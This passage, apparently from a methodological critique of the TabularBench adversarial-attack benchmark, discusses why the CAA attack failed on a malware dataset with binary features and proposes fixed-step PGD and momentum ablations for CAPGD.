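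*TabularBench* also includes a malware dataset with 24,222 features, on which CAA failed completely against every model. The paper describes the dataset as hard to attack because it has so many features and each constraint involves most of them. The radius may be just as important. Some features are binary, such as whether a program imports a given function. If they run from 0 to 1, adding one import moves the example a distance of 1, twice the permitted total. The attack could then change only numerical features, and only slightly, whatever step-size rule it used.

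None of these tests compares CAPGD with a fixed-step version of PGD that has the same penalised loss, repair, starting points and number of gradients. Such a comparison would need to try several step lengths, as Croce and Hein did on images, and leave out MOEVA. The same experiment could include a version without momentum, by setting α to 1, and one with a first step of ε, since both changes are small and the attack runs in seconds.
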